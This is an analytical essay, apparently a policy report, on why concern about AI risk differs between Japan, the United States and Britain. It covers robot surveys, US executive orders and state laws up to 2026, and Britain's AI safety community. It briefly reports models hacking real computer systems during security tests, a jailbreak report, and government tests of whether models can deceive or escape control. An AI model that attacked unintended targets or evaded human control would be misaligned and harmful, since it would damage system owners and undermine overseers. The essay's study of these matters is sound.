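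| Country | Participants | Interacting with robots | Robots' influence on society | Robots and emotions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 59 | 1.49 | 2.32 | 2.77 |
| Britain | 58 | 1.67 | 2.71 | 2.62 |
| Japan | 135 | 1.75 | 2.63 | 2.84 |
| Netherlands | 41 | 2.05 | 2.61 | 2.71 |
| Germany | 109 | 2.10 | 2.94 | 2.49 |
| China | 44 | 2.17 | 2.83 | 2.60 |
| Mexico | 21 | 3.64 | 3.09 | 2.30 |

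Americans, the main audience for *The Terminator*, were the least negative about interacting with robots and about robots' influence on society. The Japanese were less negative than the Germans about interacting with robots but did not differ significantly from the British or Americans. The Japanese had the most negative average score on emotions, though only the gap with Germany was statistically significant. Bartneck and colleagues suggest that people who see more robots also know more about their shortcomings.

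The samples were not representative. Aibo enthusiasts, who were more positive than other participants, made up about 60% of the Japanese and American groups but only 38% of the German one. This probably makes Germans look more hostile by comparison. It isn't a reason to think the Japanese are unusually fond of robots after all, since the Japanese and American groups had similar shares of enthusiasts.

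People may also give the answer their culture expects. To get around this, MacDorman and colleagues added implicit association tests to a questionnaire for staff at Indiana University and Osaka University, 731 of whom completed at least one part. In these tests, people sort pictures and words as quickly as they can using two keys. Someone who associates robots with weapons will be faster when robots and weapons share a key than when humans and weapons do.

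The Osaka academics had far more experience of robots than the Americans, including seeing them in the media, but their attitudes were only slightly warmer. Both groups preferred people to robots. Among men, who made up 95% of the Osaka group, the gap between the countries was about half a point on a seven-point scale. The groups did not differ on the test of pleasant associations. Both groups associated weapons more with robots than with humans, the Americans somewhat more strongly.

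The Americans' answers to the questionnaire only partly matched that association. The Americans rated robots as slightly unsafe, while the Japanese were neutral, but the Americans were also more likely to say that people are more threatening than robots. MacDorman and colleagues caution that implicit tests can detect associations that people have absorbed from their culture but do not endorse. For example, an American professor may link robots with guns because of films and still think that people are more dangerous.

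Comparisons with Britain are no more consistent. Syrdal and colleagues asked 335 people in Britain and Japan how they felt about humanoid robots becoming widespread. About 52% of the British answers contained nothing negative, compared with 29% of the Japanese answers. But the British survey went first to people who had taken part in robot experiments, and they passed it on to others they knew, so the sample may have been unusually friendly to robots. In an online survey that Nomura, Syrdal and Dautenhahn reported in *Differences on social acceptance of humanoid robots between Japan and the UK*, the British were more negative than the Japanese.

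### Robots that resemble people

Some of the confusion clears up if the difference is about humanlike robots rather than robots in general. In *Cross-Cultural Differences in Comfort with Humanlike Robots*, Castelo and Sarvary (2022) tested this in three online experiments. In one, 393 Americans and Japanese each rated, from 0 to 10, how comfortable they would be with the person or robot in a single picture. The pictures included Kuri, which is plainly a machine, and Nadine, a robot with humanlike skin and hair. Some participants saw the woman on whom Nadine is modelled, labelled as either a human or a robot.

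| Picture | Americans | Japanese |
|---|---|---|
| Woman, labelled as a human | 8.35 | 7.42 |
| Kuri | 6.77 | 6.97 |
| The same woman, labelled as a robot | 4.61 | 5.68 |
| Nadine | 3.34 | 5.19 |

Both groups put the pictures in the same order, but human likeness bothered the Americans more. In another experiment, Americans were less comfortable with a robot when they read that it could understand and express emotions, while the Japanese were slightly more comfortable. The Japanese also believed more strongly that robots have a soul, averaging 2.9 on an 11-point scale from "not at all" to "completely", against 0.7 for Americans. This is the best evidence for the religious explanation, but it is modest. The Japanese average was still much closer to "not at all", and among the Japanese who read about the emotional robot, belief in robots' minds and souls was only weakly correlated with comfort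 (0.25). The Americans were slightly more comfortable than the Japanese even with that robot, and much more comfortable with the emotionless version.

People in the two countries also behave differently when money is at stake. *Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries* (Karpus, Shirai and colleagues, 2025) compared 600 people in Japan who played economic games with 604 Americans from an earlier study. In one game, the first player could either stop, which gave both players 30 points, or trust the second player, who then chose between 70 points each and taking 100 while the first got nothing. American participants cooperated less with an AI partner than with a human, and felt bad about exploiting humans but not machines. Japanese participants cooperated equally with both, and felt the same about exploiting either.

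These experiments may show that Japanese people are readier to treat an AI as a partner, but they don't show that Japanese people think AI is safe. Someone who believes a machine has a will of its own might more easily imagine it disobeying. None of the experiments tested this, and most used physical robots, while frontier AI systems are mainly software.

The attitude extends beyond Japan. *Cultural Variation in Attitudes Toward Social Chatbots* (Folk, Wu and Heine, 2025) found that students with an East Asian background expected to enjoy talking to a chatbot more than students with a European background, and disapproved less of other people bonding with one. Greater exposure to chatbots in East Asia did not fully account for the difference, according to PsyPost's *East Asians more open to chatbot companionship than Westerners*. Shinto can't fully explain this pattern, since most East Asians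 have never practised it.

### Experiments with fiction

To find out whether stories themselves change attitudes, researchers have to give different stories to similar people. In one experiment, psychologists showed one group a full-length film with a humanoid robot in a main role and another group a control film. The first group had a clearer idea afterwards of what humanoid robots are. People with a clearer idea also tended to feel more personally connected to the robots, and that connection predicted more willingness to buy or use one. The results held two weeks later, so a film can make people more accepting of robots, at least for a while.

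Campaigners for a ban on autonomous weapons call them "killer robots", a phrase strongly associated with science fiction, and critics accuse the campaigners of using it to scare the public. Charli Carpenter, an American political scientist, tested the phrase in a survey and reports that support for a ban campaign did not differ between questions that used it and questions that said "fully autonomous weapons". She concludes that campaigners are channelling an existing fear, not creating one. But the experiment can't show where that fear came from. It could still come from science fiction, because respondents who had watched films about killer robots for thirty years would not need the phrase to remind them.

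Survey evidence also fits poorly with the claim that friendly stories produce friendly attitudes. Among those who told Syrdal and colleagues where their impressions of humanoid robots came from, 68% of the Japanese named only fictional sources, compared with 57% of the British. Yet the Japanese in this sample voiced more negative feelings, the opposite of what would be expected if Astro Boy and Doraemon teach people to be at ease with robots. *The Social Impact of AI and Robot Representations in Science Fiction*, a review of research published up to 2025, concludes that science fiction gives people a frame of reference for thinking about AI, but that its effect on laypeople is complex and depends heavily on context.

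### China and South Korea

China offers a test of the science-fiction explanation because its own films now feature dangerous machines too, as in the 2023 blockbuster *The Wandering Earth 2*. Rees's *Uncanny Valets* cites a 2018 survey in which 65% of Chinese respondents expected robots and AI to improve job opportunities. If frightening stories had a quick effect, that optimism should have faded after the film, but China still showed one of the strongest emerging-economy premiums in the Melbourne and KPMG survey of late 2024 and early 2025. The test is weak, though, because it sets one film against decades of other influences, and people can enjoy a disaster film without changing their minds about their job prospects.

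How Chinese and American attitudes compare depends on the type of machine. *Understanding Public Perceptions of AI Conversational Agents* covers about a million social media posts on chatbots and voice assistants. Chinese users generally expressed positive emotions and treated these systems as a source of pleasure, while Americans saw them as tools and were ambivalent. But in Bartneck and colleagues' survey, the Chinese participants were significantly more negative about interacting with robots than the Americans, British and Japanese. Only 44 Chinese people took part, and China has changed rapidly in the nearly twenty years since.

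South Korea's attitudes are harder to explain by religion. The country has no Shinto tradition, and Christians outnumber Buddhists there. Yet South Koreans were the least concerned people in Pew's survey, much less concerned than the Japanese. Practical explanations fit the country better. In the figures that Yam and colleagues cite, South Korea, Singapore and Japan had the most robots relative to their populations or workforces, and all three are rich countries with relaxed attitudes to AI. Korean parents were also less resistant than Spanish or Japanese parents to robots that teach children, perhaps because online learning was already common in Korea. Rees adds that South Korea, like Japan, retrains workers whom robots replace and moves them to other jobs.

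Concern also varies among Western countries, although Western audiences watch many of the same films. In Pew's survey, Germans were about as concerned as the Japanese, while Americans were far more concerned. Hollywood films and Christianity are common to both Germany and the United States, so neither can easily explain such a wide gap between them.

### From fiction to policy

Japan's government has acted on the dangers of AI, which is evidence against the idea that friendly robot stories made its officials complacent. In 2023 it led the Hiroshima AI Process, through which the G7 countries agreed on principles and a voluntary code of conduct for developers of advanced AI, and in 2024 it founded an AI safety institute.

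Diplomacy is a simpler explanation. Japan held the G7 presidency in 2023, when AI had become an urgent topic for all its members, and Britain and the United States had already announced institutes of their own. A voluntary code also places little burden on Japanese companies, so it is evidence of stated concern but only weak evidence of what officials believe. Fiction could still affect how such issues reach the public. Carpenter found that the phrase "killer robots" seemed to influence media coverage but did not change support for a ban campaign.

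Culture may have more influence on which danger people picture. Syrdal and colleagues also asked what humanoid robots should not do. Among the British who answered, 71% named tasks that call for human qualities, such as caring for people or making decisions, compared with 41% of the Japanese. Objecting to robots making decisions is closer to a fear of losing control than to a fear of misuse. The other Japanese answers included crime and war, which are closer to misuse because the robot may be doing exactly what its owner wants.

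People's estimates of how likely a catastrophe is don't follow the same pattern. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, researchers educated in Asia thought human extinction from AI more likely than those educated in the West did. Asia is much larger than Japan, and researchers are not typical of the public, but this is the opposite of what one would expect if growing up with stories about friendly robots made people think AI less dangerous.

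## The United States: does closeness to the leading laboratories raise concern?

Most frontier laboratories are in the United States, and Americans are among the most worried people in many surveys about AI. The proximity explanation links these facts by proposing that information about AI reaches people near the laboratories first. Laboratory staff use new systems weeks or months before the public does, and they talk to investors, officials and friends. When some of them leave and issue warnings, they can most easily reach local journalists and legislators. Accidents may also happen near the laboratories first if companies test new systems on their own staff and domestic customers. People nearby should therefore worry earlier than people elsewhere, but not necessarily more in the end, because the news spreads.

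The part about accidents is the weakest, since a program can break into computers on any continent. The explanation also assumes that what people learn up close is alarming. An engineer who watches a system fail at simple tasks every day may be calmer than someone who has only read about it.

People close to the laboratories also gain most if development goes ahead. They hold many of the shares and jobs, and their government gains tax revenue and military and diplomatic power. The White House's July 2025 order *Promoting the Export of the American AI Technology Stack* gives "continued technological dominance" as a reason for helping American companies sell AI abroad. Closeness to the laboratories could make a government more worried but less willing to act on its worries.

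### Federal policy changed while the laboratories stayed put

In October 2023 President Biden ordered companies developing the most powerful models to test them and share the results with the government. The order's definition of such models listed three dangers: helping non-experts make weapons of mass destruction, enabling powerful cyberattacks, and evading human control through deception.

Donald Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment* describes the change of tone. In Paris in February, Vice President JD Vance dismissed "hand-wringing about safety". David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, blamed the warnings on a "doomer industrial complex". In June 2025 the Commerce Department removed "safety" from the name of its AI Safety Institute. Trump's July 2025 action plan treated AI as a race that America had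 to win, though it also told agencies to test frontier models for national security risks and to invest in research on controlling AI.

US officials' concern about AI fell between October 2023 and January 2025, even though the laboratories' models became much more capable. The obvious cause is the change of governing party after the 2024 election. If closeness to the laboratories were the main influence on officials, their concern should have grown.

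The next reversal happened under the same president. In April 2026 Anthropic, a San Francisco laboratory, announced Mythos, a model so good at finding and exploiting software flaws that the company let only about 50 other companies use it. GZERO Media's *Could Mythos prompt Trump admin U-turn on AI regulation* reports that three days later Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve head Jerome Powell called in finance leaders to discuss the threat to banks. Within another week officials were meeting Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Fortune (2026) reported that Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, planned to ask him for his views on the model.

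The proximity explanation predicts this kind of early warning. The European Commission was also concerned about Mythos but didn't confirm an agreement on access until 1 June, as PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* (2026) reports. But distance doesn't always prevent access, since British government testers examine frontier models from London.

American officials then disagreed about what to do. A draft order would have given the government up to 90 days to examine new models. Sacks, who had left his White House job in March, called Trump, and Trump scrapped the draft on 21 May, according to TechCentral.ie's *Division in the White House after Trump scraps executive order on AI* (2026). The Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) reports that Sacks dropped his opposition once the period shrank to 30 days. Trump signed that version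 on 2 June. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* sets up a voluntary scheme for developers to show the government their most capable models before release, and rules out a compulsory licence.

Ten days later the Commerce Department used export controls to bar all foreign nationals from Anthropic's two newest models, Mythos 5 and its public version, Fable 5. SiliconANGLE's *White House forces Anthropic to disable new frontier models* (2026) reports that the ban included even Anthropic's foreign employees. The company could not easily sort its users by nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* attributes the ban to a report from Amazon about a jailbreak, a way of getting round a model's safeguards. The department lifted the controls at the end of June. By then OpenAI,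 also under government pressure, had limited its new GPT-5.6 models to customers whom officials had vetted. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) argued that the voluntary scheme was in practice a licensing regime.

The export order seems to have gone against American economic interests. It hurt a leading American company, and RANE's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) warned that such restrictions could hand a victory to Chinese competitors. But the Pentagon was already in a dispute with Anthropic over the military use of its models, and Transformer found it hard to tell whether the motive was safety or dislike of the company. The pressure on OpenAI, which had no comparable dispute with the government, suggests that dislike of Anthropic was not the only reason.

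The official worry was that others would misuse American AI, not that humans would lose control of it. Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman (2026), in *US lifts curbs on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*, report fears of misuse by military intelligence in China, Russia and other countries. The June order selects models for review by their cyber capabilities alone, and omits the danger of AI evading human control, which Biden's order had mentioned. Closeness to the laboratories had alarmed the government about misuse by others, which officials could fear without doubting that Americans would stay in control of the technology.

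Personnel also affected the policy. Sacks had left, and Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) reports that Wiles was receptive when Bessent, whose department deals with the banks, raised concerns about Mythos. Electoral pressure was another reason, according to GZERO Media, because only a minority of voters viewed AI positively and a growing number feared for their jobs.

The wish to stay ahead remained strong. In September 2026, after Trump had called for leaving AI "exactly where it is", *White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety* (Gold, 2026) described the administration and its allies as isolated in wanting faster development without government rules. In October, *Inside Trump's new AI playbook* (Curi, 2026) reported that the task force was divided. Bessent and Wiles had encouraged some oversight, while Sacks and the Pentagon's Emil Michael were wary of anything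 that might slow the companies down. Scott Kupor, the task force's co-chair, said there was no disagreement with the president that "we need to win". All these officials worked in the same government and could talk to the same laboratories, so closeness to the laboratories can't explain why they disagreed.

### Which states acted

Some states have gone further than the federal government. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, requires large frontier developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act, which became law that December, will require reports within 72 hours, starting in January 2027. Illinois followed in July 2026 with the first state law to require annual independent audits of these companies, beginning in 2028.

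California is home to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, and it acted first, as the proximity explanation predicts. But the audit requirement comes from Illinois, which has no frontier laboratory. Closeness may even have slowed California down. In September 2024 Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a tougher bill that OpenAI, Google and Meta had opposed. Illinois can require audits at little cost to its own economy because the companies that will pay for them are elsewhere. California's law burdens some of the state's largest employers, so it is better evidence of what politicians believe than the Illinois law is.

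Party fits the pattern better than distance does, since Democrats control all three states. But Republicans worry too. Platformer relays a report that Trump officials pressed Republican lawmakers in Nebraska and Tennessee to weaken or abandon bills on AI safety and transparency, and Nebraska is far from any frontier laboratory. Party may therefore affect whether bills survive more than whether legislators worry, because defying a Republican White House is riskier for a Republican than for a Democrat. Democratic states face a different kind of federal pressure. Trump has ordered his administration to challenge "onerous" state AI laws, and Jenner & Block's *Trump Administration Issues Executive Order in Attempt to Preempt State AI Laws* names California and Colorado as the likely main targets.

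Local politicians who expect similar risks from AI can also disagree about regulating it. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) reports surveys of elected officials from counties, towns and cities, 524 in 2022 and 504 in 2023. Democrats and Republicans expected broadly similar risks and benefits from AI, but in 2022, 75% of Democrats thought the government should regulate it, compared with 43% of Republicans.

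By 2023 these figures had risen to 84% and 68%. The share of all officials who expected AI to have a negative overall effect up to 2100 rose from 35% to 55%. The main event between the two surveys was the release of ChatGPT, which anyone with an internet connection could try. If ChatGPT caused the change, officials did not need to live near OpenAI to become more worried.

### Do the people who build AI worry more?

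The proximity explanation can also be tested on individuals. If seeing AI up close makes people worry, researchers in companies should worry more than those in universities, who rarely see unreleased models. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, however, both groups gave a median probability of 5% to human extinction from AI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* (2025), which presents a panel of experts who regularly forecast AI developments, also found no systematic differences between the predictions of computer scientists, people in industry, economists and policy professionals. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* compared employees of AI companies with four other groups, including the general public, and the median person in every group expected substantial progress by 2030.

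These tests are not decisive, because "industry" includes people who use AI to detect bank fraud and have never seen an unreleased frontier model. Where researchers were educated does seem to matter, but those educated in Asia thought extinction more likely than those educated in the West did, which is the opposite of what we would expect if proximity raised concern. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* also found that researchers educated in Asia expected machines to outperform humans at every task 11 years earlier than other researchers did. People who expect powerful AI sooner may see less time to make it safe, which could explain some of the difference in concern.

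The survey that people most often cite against fears of extinction is from University College London. For *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) surveyed 4,260 researchers in the summer of 2024. They asked "What one thing most worries you about AI?" and sorted the written replies by subject. Only about 3% named existential risk, such as an AI takeover or human extinction. Malicious use, other misuse, misinformation and jobs were all more common worries. Karanam, in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, adds that the 3% figure was consistent across academia and industry.

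The two surveys asked different questions, so their results may not conflict. A researcher who thinks extinction has a 5% chance and misinformation is certain could reasonably name misinformation as the main worry. The 3% for existential risk also excludes the 4.0% of replies about alignment and control, meaning whether AI will follow human values and stay under human control, and the 1.0% about humans losing their power to act. Together, the three subjects make up at most 8.4% of replies, and the true share may be lower because some replies counted under more than one subject. Fear of losing control is still a minority worry in this survey, but it's more common than the 3% suggests.

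O'Donovan and colleagues criticise the extinction survey for treating researchers as forecasters and for coming from an organisation focused on existential risk. Katja Grace, who leads it, defends its methods in AI Impacts' *FAQ*. Its own results show how much wording matters. Some researchers estimated the chance that AI advances would cause extinction or similarly severe disempowerment, while others estimated the chance that human inability to control AI would do so. Every catastrophe of the second kind is also one of the first kind, so

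P(catastrophe from inability to control AI) ≤ P(catastrophe from AI)

The median answer was 10% for catastrophe from inability to control AI but 5% for catastrophe from AI in general, which includes that cause. Different people answered the two questions, so nobody contradicted themselves, but mentioning a particular cause seems to have made catastrophe easier to imagine. The 2022 survey found the same gap. In a related study, college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI differed by a factor of nearly a million depending on how researchers asked. Their estimates were much lower when they first saw the odds of other unlikely events.

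A more recent survey, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), asked about smaller disasters. It defined a major harm event as one in which AI kills at least 50 people or causes $100 billion in damage. The table compares answers to five questions.

| Question | Who answered | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| How likely are AI advances to cause extinction or similar disempowerment? | 1,321 AI researchers, 2023 | Median 5% |
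| How likely is human inability to control AI to cause it? | 661 AI researchers, 2023 | Median 10% |
| What one thing most worries you about AI? | 3,718 AI researchers, 2024 | 3.4% existential risk, 4.0% alignment and control |
| Do AI's risks outweigh its benefits? | AI researchers, 2024 | 9% yes |
| How likely is a major AI harm event by 2050? | AI experts, 2026 | Median 62% |

The wording of a question can change whether experts or the public appear more worried. In Britain, 28% of the public thought AI's risks outweighed its benefits, three times the share among the researchers surveyed by O'Donovan and colleagues. But public members of the American forecasting panel gave a major harm event a 35% probability, while the experts gave it 62%. Experts may expect serious accidents and still think the benefits outweigh the risks.

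Survey results also depend on who chooses to answer. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports answers to a similar extinction question from the audience of an event at Harvard University. The median answer before the event was about 50%, ten times the figure for AI researchers. People who go to a talk on existential risk are unlikely to be typical of Harvard, let alone of the United States.

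Beliefs about where AI is heading predict worry better than a researcher's employer does. O'Donovan and colleagues found that 5% of those who thought artificial general intelligence inevitable worried most about existential risk or alignment, compared with 1% of those who didn't. In the *Harvard Undergraduate Survey on Generative AI* (2024), around 40% of students agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, and those who had taken an AI class were more likely to agree. The class may have persuaded them, or students who already took AI seriously may have been more likely to enrol.

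The heads of the laboratories are more worried than most researchers. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) reports that the vast majority of its forecasts fall far short of these leaders' warnings about imminent superintelligence. The leaders see unreleased systems, which supports the proximity explanation. But they also raise money by promising powerful AI, and some founded their companies because they were already worried, so in their case concern led to proximity.

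Sociologists of technology have found that people closest to a technology tend to be less certain about it than those one step removed. O'Donovan and colleagues think the same is true of AI. Their survey shows that researchers' opinions vary widely, but it doesn't measure whether certainty rises with distance. If they are right, an official who hears about AI from a laboratory's executives could be more confident of disaster, or of success, than the engineers who train the models.

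### Warnings that travel

Much of what laboratories know eventually becomes public. When they release a model, they usually publish a system card, which describes the model's abilities and the results of safety tests. An official in Nairobi can read it on the same day as one in Washington. For such information, being close to a laboratory is an advantage only until the laboratory publishes it.

Some companies also publish accounts of what went wrong. In September 2026 Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident in which its models hacked real computer systems during security tests. These incidents resemble loss of control more than misuse by foreign spies does, because nobody intended the models to attack real targets. That same month Gold found the White House isolated in its resistance to rules on AI. Governments with access to the same public reports responded differently, so something other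 than the information must explain the difference.

Published evidence can also leave readers unsure. Uuk and colleagues say they graded loss of control "weakly plausible" because the science of testing AI is immature. Someone with access to a laboratory's unreleased models could run more realistic tests instead of waiting for better studies.

The American government may also be making public knowledge private. Under the June order, its tests of models' cyber capabilities are classified. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reports that officials finished the voluntary testing framework in August but did not publish it. By November, staff at the Commerce Department's testing centre were reporting informally to the White House, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026), which raised doubts about the centre's independence. Other governments can't rely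 on Washington to share what it learns, so those that want this knowledge may need their own access to the models and people who can test them.

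## Britain: a safety community with access to government

In 2023 Britain persuaded the leading AI laboratories to let it examine their models early, and hired its own researchers to do the work. Three years later its AI Security Institute was the only body outside the United States to get early access to Anthropic's Mythos models, according to *Burnham Has a Narrow Window to Shape UK AI Policy* (Cavanaugh and Singer, 2026). Britain's only frontier laboratory, Google DeepMind, is owned by an American company. A common explanation for the government's early interest is that Britain has many people who study catastrophic risks from AI, and some of them can reach ministers.

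Political scientists expect such epistemic communities to have the most influence when officials face an unfamiliar technical problem, and British politicians were unfamiliar with AI. In *The silent coup*, Dunn (2026) describes a 2021 meeting at which James Phillips, a neuroscientist who had joined the prime minister's staff, was asked "What's AI?" when he tried to warn a group of MPs that AI models could reflect somebody else's political views.

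### How the community reached officials

Britain's safety community began with research. The philosopher Nick Bostrom founded Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute in 2005, and it studied threats to human survival until it closed in 2024. Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk followed in 2012. People from these circles also wrote directly for officials. In June 2021 the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a think tank, published *Future Proof* (Ord and Mercer, 2021), which set out how Britain could prepare for extreme risks. The think tank later worked with the national institute for data science on *Strengthening Resilience to AI Risk* (CETaS and CLTR, 2023), a guide for policymakers.

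People moved between these organisations and government. Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher who helped found effective altruism, advised the Prime Minister's Office and the Cabinet Office. Jade Leung worked at the Future of Humanity Institute and led a governance team at OpenAI before becoming the prime minister's AI adviser. She is now vice-chair of the government's AI Security Institute, which lists an Oxford professor and a former Google DeepMind scientist among its other leaders.

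Philanthropists paid for much of the early work. Effective Ventures Foundation (UK), an effective altruist charity, made grants to organisations including the Future of Humanity Institute, according to its *Trustees' Report for the Year Ended 30 June 2024* (2024). Jaan Tallinn, an Estonian co-founder of Skype, helped to set up the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge. He was also an early investor in DeepMind, which Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded in London in 2010. The safety community and the laboratories sometimes lobbied together. For example, the Cambridge centre, two other safety organisations and OpenAI submitted a joint response to a government review of computing power.

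### From a line in a strategy to Bletchley Park

In its September 2021 *National AI Strategy*, the UK government said it took seriously "the long term risk of non-aligned Artificial General Intelligence", meaning very capable AI that does not share human aims. Some effective altruists credited *Future Proof*, published three months earlier. The timing fits, but it doesn't show who put the passage there. The passage is still good evidence of the community's influence, because it appeared more than a year before ChatGPT, when few voters were thinking about AI. But it required nothing of the government, and most of the strategy aimed to encourage innovation.

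Personal contact produced the next change. Dunn, who interviewed dozens of officials, advisers and technologists, reports that Henry de Zoete joined the prime minister's staff in 2022 after working in Silicon Valley with Sam Altman, head of OpenAI. De Zoete told Simon Case, then head of the civil service, that executives from OpenAI and Anthropic had warned the White House that they did not fully understand their own models. He arranged the same briefing for the British government. In early 2023 Altman met the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, and demonstrated a convincing fake voice. Geoffrey Hinton, a British-Canadian AI pioneer, warned a Cabinet Office minister about superintelligence, and Hassabis briefed Sunak on whether AI threatened human existence.

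The government set up a taskforce in April 2023. Its chair, the technology investor Ian Hogarth, had just published an essay urging companies to slow the race to "God-like AI". In May, Altman, Hassabis and Anthropic's Dario Amodei came to Downing Street. TIME's *Inside the U.K.'s Bold Experiment in AI Safety* (2025) reports that Sunak surprised them by turning the discussion from economic opportunities to risks, and got all three to promise the taskforce early access to their models.

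Groups from outside the safety community wanted something similar. The Tony Blair Institute, the former prime minister's think tank, proposed that the taskforce report directly to the prime minister. The institute presented safe AI as an industry that Britain could lead.

Sunak held the first global AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. The European Union and 28 countries, including China, signed a declaration that frontier AI could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". The Institute for Government's *Rishi Sunak's AI summit gamble paid off* called the event a success for Sunak, but suggested that other governments had humoured Britain's wish to lead as much as they had embraced it.

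The taskforce then became the AI Safety Institute. Its budget of £100 million was about ten times that of its American counterpart. TIME reports that in its first year it tested 16 models, at least three of them before release, and checked whether models could help with biological, chemical or computer attacks or escape their makers' control. It had no legal power to make companies cooperate. When officials asked for the models' weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves, the companies refused, and the officials decided that staying on good terms with them was more important. Other governments still copied the institute, since renamed the AI Security Institute. By its own count, it had ten equivalents in an international network a year after Bletchley.

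The people known to have persuaded ministers in 2022 and 2023 were mostly company executives, along with Hinton and de Zoete. De Zoete's background was in political campaigning and technology investment, not existential risk research. Most of Dunn's sources are anonymous, and people who were involved may exaggerate their own part. The safety community and the AI industry also overlap. Several of Anthropic's founders had ties to effective altruism, and Legg worried about dangerous AI before he co-founded DeepMind, so some of the community's ideas probably reached Sunak through AI companies.

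### Did funders or companies capture the agenda?

Critics have accused rich donors and AI companies of steering Britain's attention towards distant catastrophes and away from harms that AI was already causing. In 2023 the government dismissed eight independent advisers who had been preparing to scrutinise how public bodies used algorithms. The Record's *British government quietly sacks entire board of independent AI advisers* connects the dismissals with complaints that Sunak was focusing on headline-grabbing existential risks.

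The critics also pointed to conflicts of interest. Byline Times (2023) reported that Paul Christiano, a taskforce member and effective altruist, was working for OpenAI and advising Open Philanthropy, a large American funder of AI safety, when Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million. The Citizens' *Cronyism AI Summit Edition 1* (2023) noted that Hassabis and Suleyman had invested in a company run by Matt Clifford, who helped Sunak organise the summit. AlgorithmWatch's *Engaging with Long term AI Risk Narratives* (2025) complains more broadly that effective altruism and longtermism, a school of thought that gives great weight to the far future, get outsized resources because they suit Silicon Valley's ambitions.

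The government responded with conflict-of-interest rules. Under the terms it published with Hogarth's appointment (UK government, 2023), he agreed to sell his personal holdings in companies that built large AI models or tools to make them safe. Such rules can prevent him from profiting, but critics also objected to his beliefs, which the rules do not affect.

Companies disagreed about the focus on catastrophe, which is a further problem for the idea that industry wanted it. A former official told Dunn that Nick Clegg, then Meta's chief lobbyist, complained that the government was putting people off AI. Sunak's later career gives the critics some support. *Business Appointment Application* (2025), by ACOBA, the committee that vetted jobs for former ministers, concerns his paid post as a senior adviser to Anthropic. He took the post after leaving office, so it is better evidence of a lasting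 relationship than of his motives in 2023.

David Sacks, then at the White House, applied the charge to public opinion, claiming that Open Philanthropy had bought a global campaign about "Godlike" AI (Fortune, 2025). He cited polls in which 83% of Chinese respondents, but only 39% of Americans, thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms. Open Philanthropy replied that it supported nonpartisan work to manage AI's risks and realize its potential. Sacks's comparison proves little, because China and the United States differ in many other ways. Italy has never been a centre of AI safety funding, yet Italians were as concerned as Americans in Pew's survey.

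### Where the members live

Effective altruists survey their own movement, and Ballan's *Which cause areas do Effective Altruism community members prioritize?* puts the number of respondents in 2024 at roughly 1,850. Elsey and Moss's *EA Survey 2024* gives the share living in each country. Multiplying each country's share by 1,850 and dividing by its population gives a rough number of respondents per head.

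| Country | Share of respondents | Respondents per million people |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 34.4% | 1.9 |
| Britain | 13.5% | 3.6 |
| Germany | 7.0% | 1.5 |
| Netherlands | 5.8% | 6.0 |
| Canada | 4.8% | 2.2 |
| Australia | 3.9% | 2.7 |
| Estonia | 1.9% | 26 |

Estonia's figure comes from about 35 people, so one energetic local organiser could have produced it. Elsey and Moss warn that a small country can rank in the top ten per head in one survey and have no respondents in the next. But OscarD (2024), in *Number of EAs per capita by country*, also found high European rates in data from 2022, with Northern and Western Europe similar to English-speaking countries. Few or no respondents in 2024 came from Africa, the Middle East and South East Asia.

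Not all effective altruists work on AI, since many care most about global poverty. British respondents gave AI risk a relatively higher priority than Americans did, and 41% of them were highly engaged in the movement, compared with 24% of Americans. London had more respondents than any other city, just ahead of the San Francisco Bay Area.

The rationalist movement is more Californian, with the organisation that runs LessWrong and Yudkowsky's Machine Intelligence Research Institute both in Berkeley. Both countries have specialist testing companies. CEPA, a Washington think tank, cites METR in Berkeley and Apollo Research in London. Most large private funders are American, but the British government is unusual in funding such work on a large scale. Its AI Security Institute has £66 million a year and is distributing more than £15 million in research grants.

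The number of people in a country's safety community does not predict how concerned its government will be. The Netherlands has more survey respondents per head than Britain, but no Dutch government has sought a comparable role in AI safety. Estonia's best-known AI policy is a programme to give chatbots to secondary-school pupils. The United States has by far the most community members, and Sacks treated them as opponents while he was advising the president.

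Some governments have acted on AI safety with hardly any members of the safety community in their own countries. Singapore hosted the 2025 meeting that produced the first Singapore Consensus on AI safety research, and South Korea co-hosted the summit after Bletchley. Foreign researchers attended both events, so a government can bring in expertise from abroad for a few days. The size of a country's safety community matters less than whether officials want to listen, which the survey can't measure.

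### Community or common cause?

The community may not have caused Britain's concern. Oxford, Cambridge and University College London attract people who are good at philosophy and computer science, and such people might have founded both the risk centres and DeepMind, and also advised ministers. Consistent with this, about 34% of survey respondents living in Britain came from another country, compared with 12% in the United States, so Britain's universities and jobs seem to have drawn many members there. More recently, the government's institute has also attracted members by employing over 100 technical staff, so part of London's community is a result of official concern.

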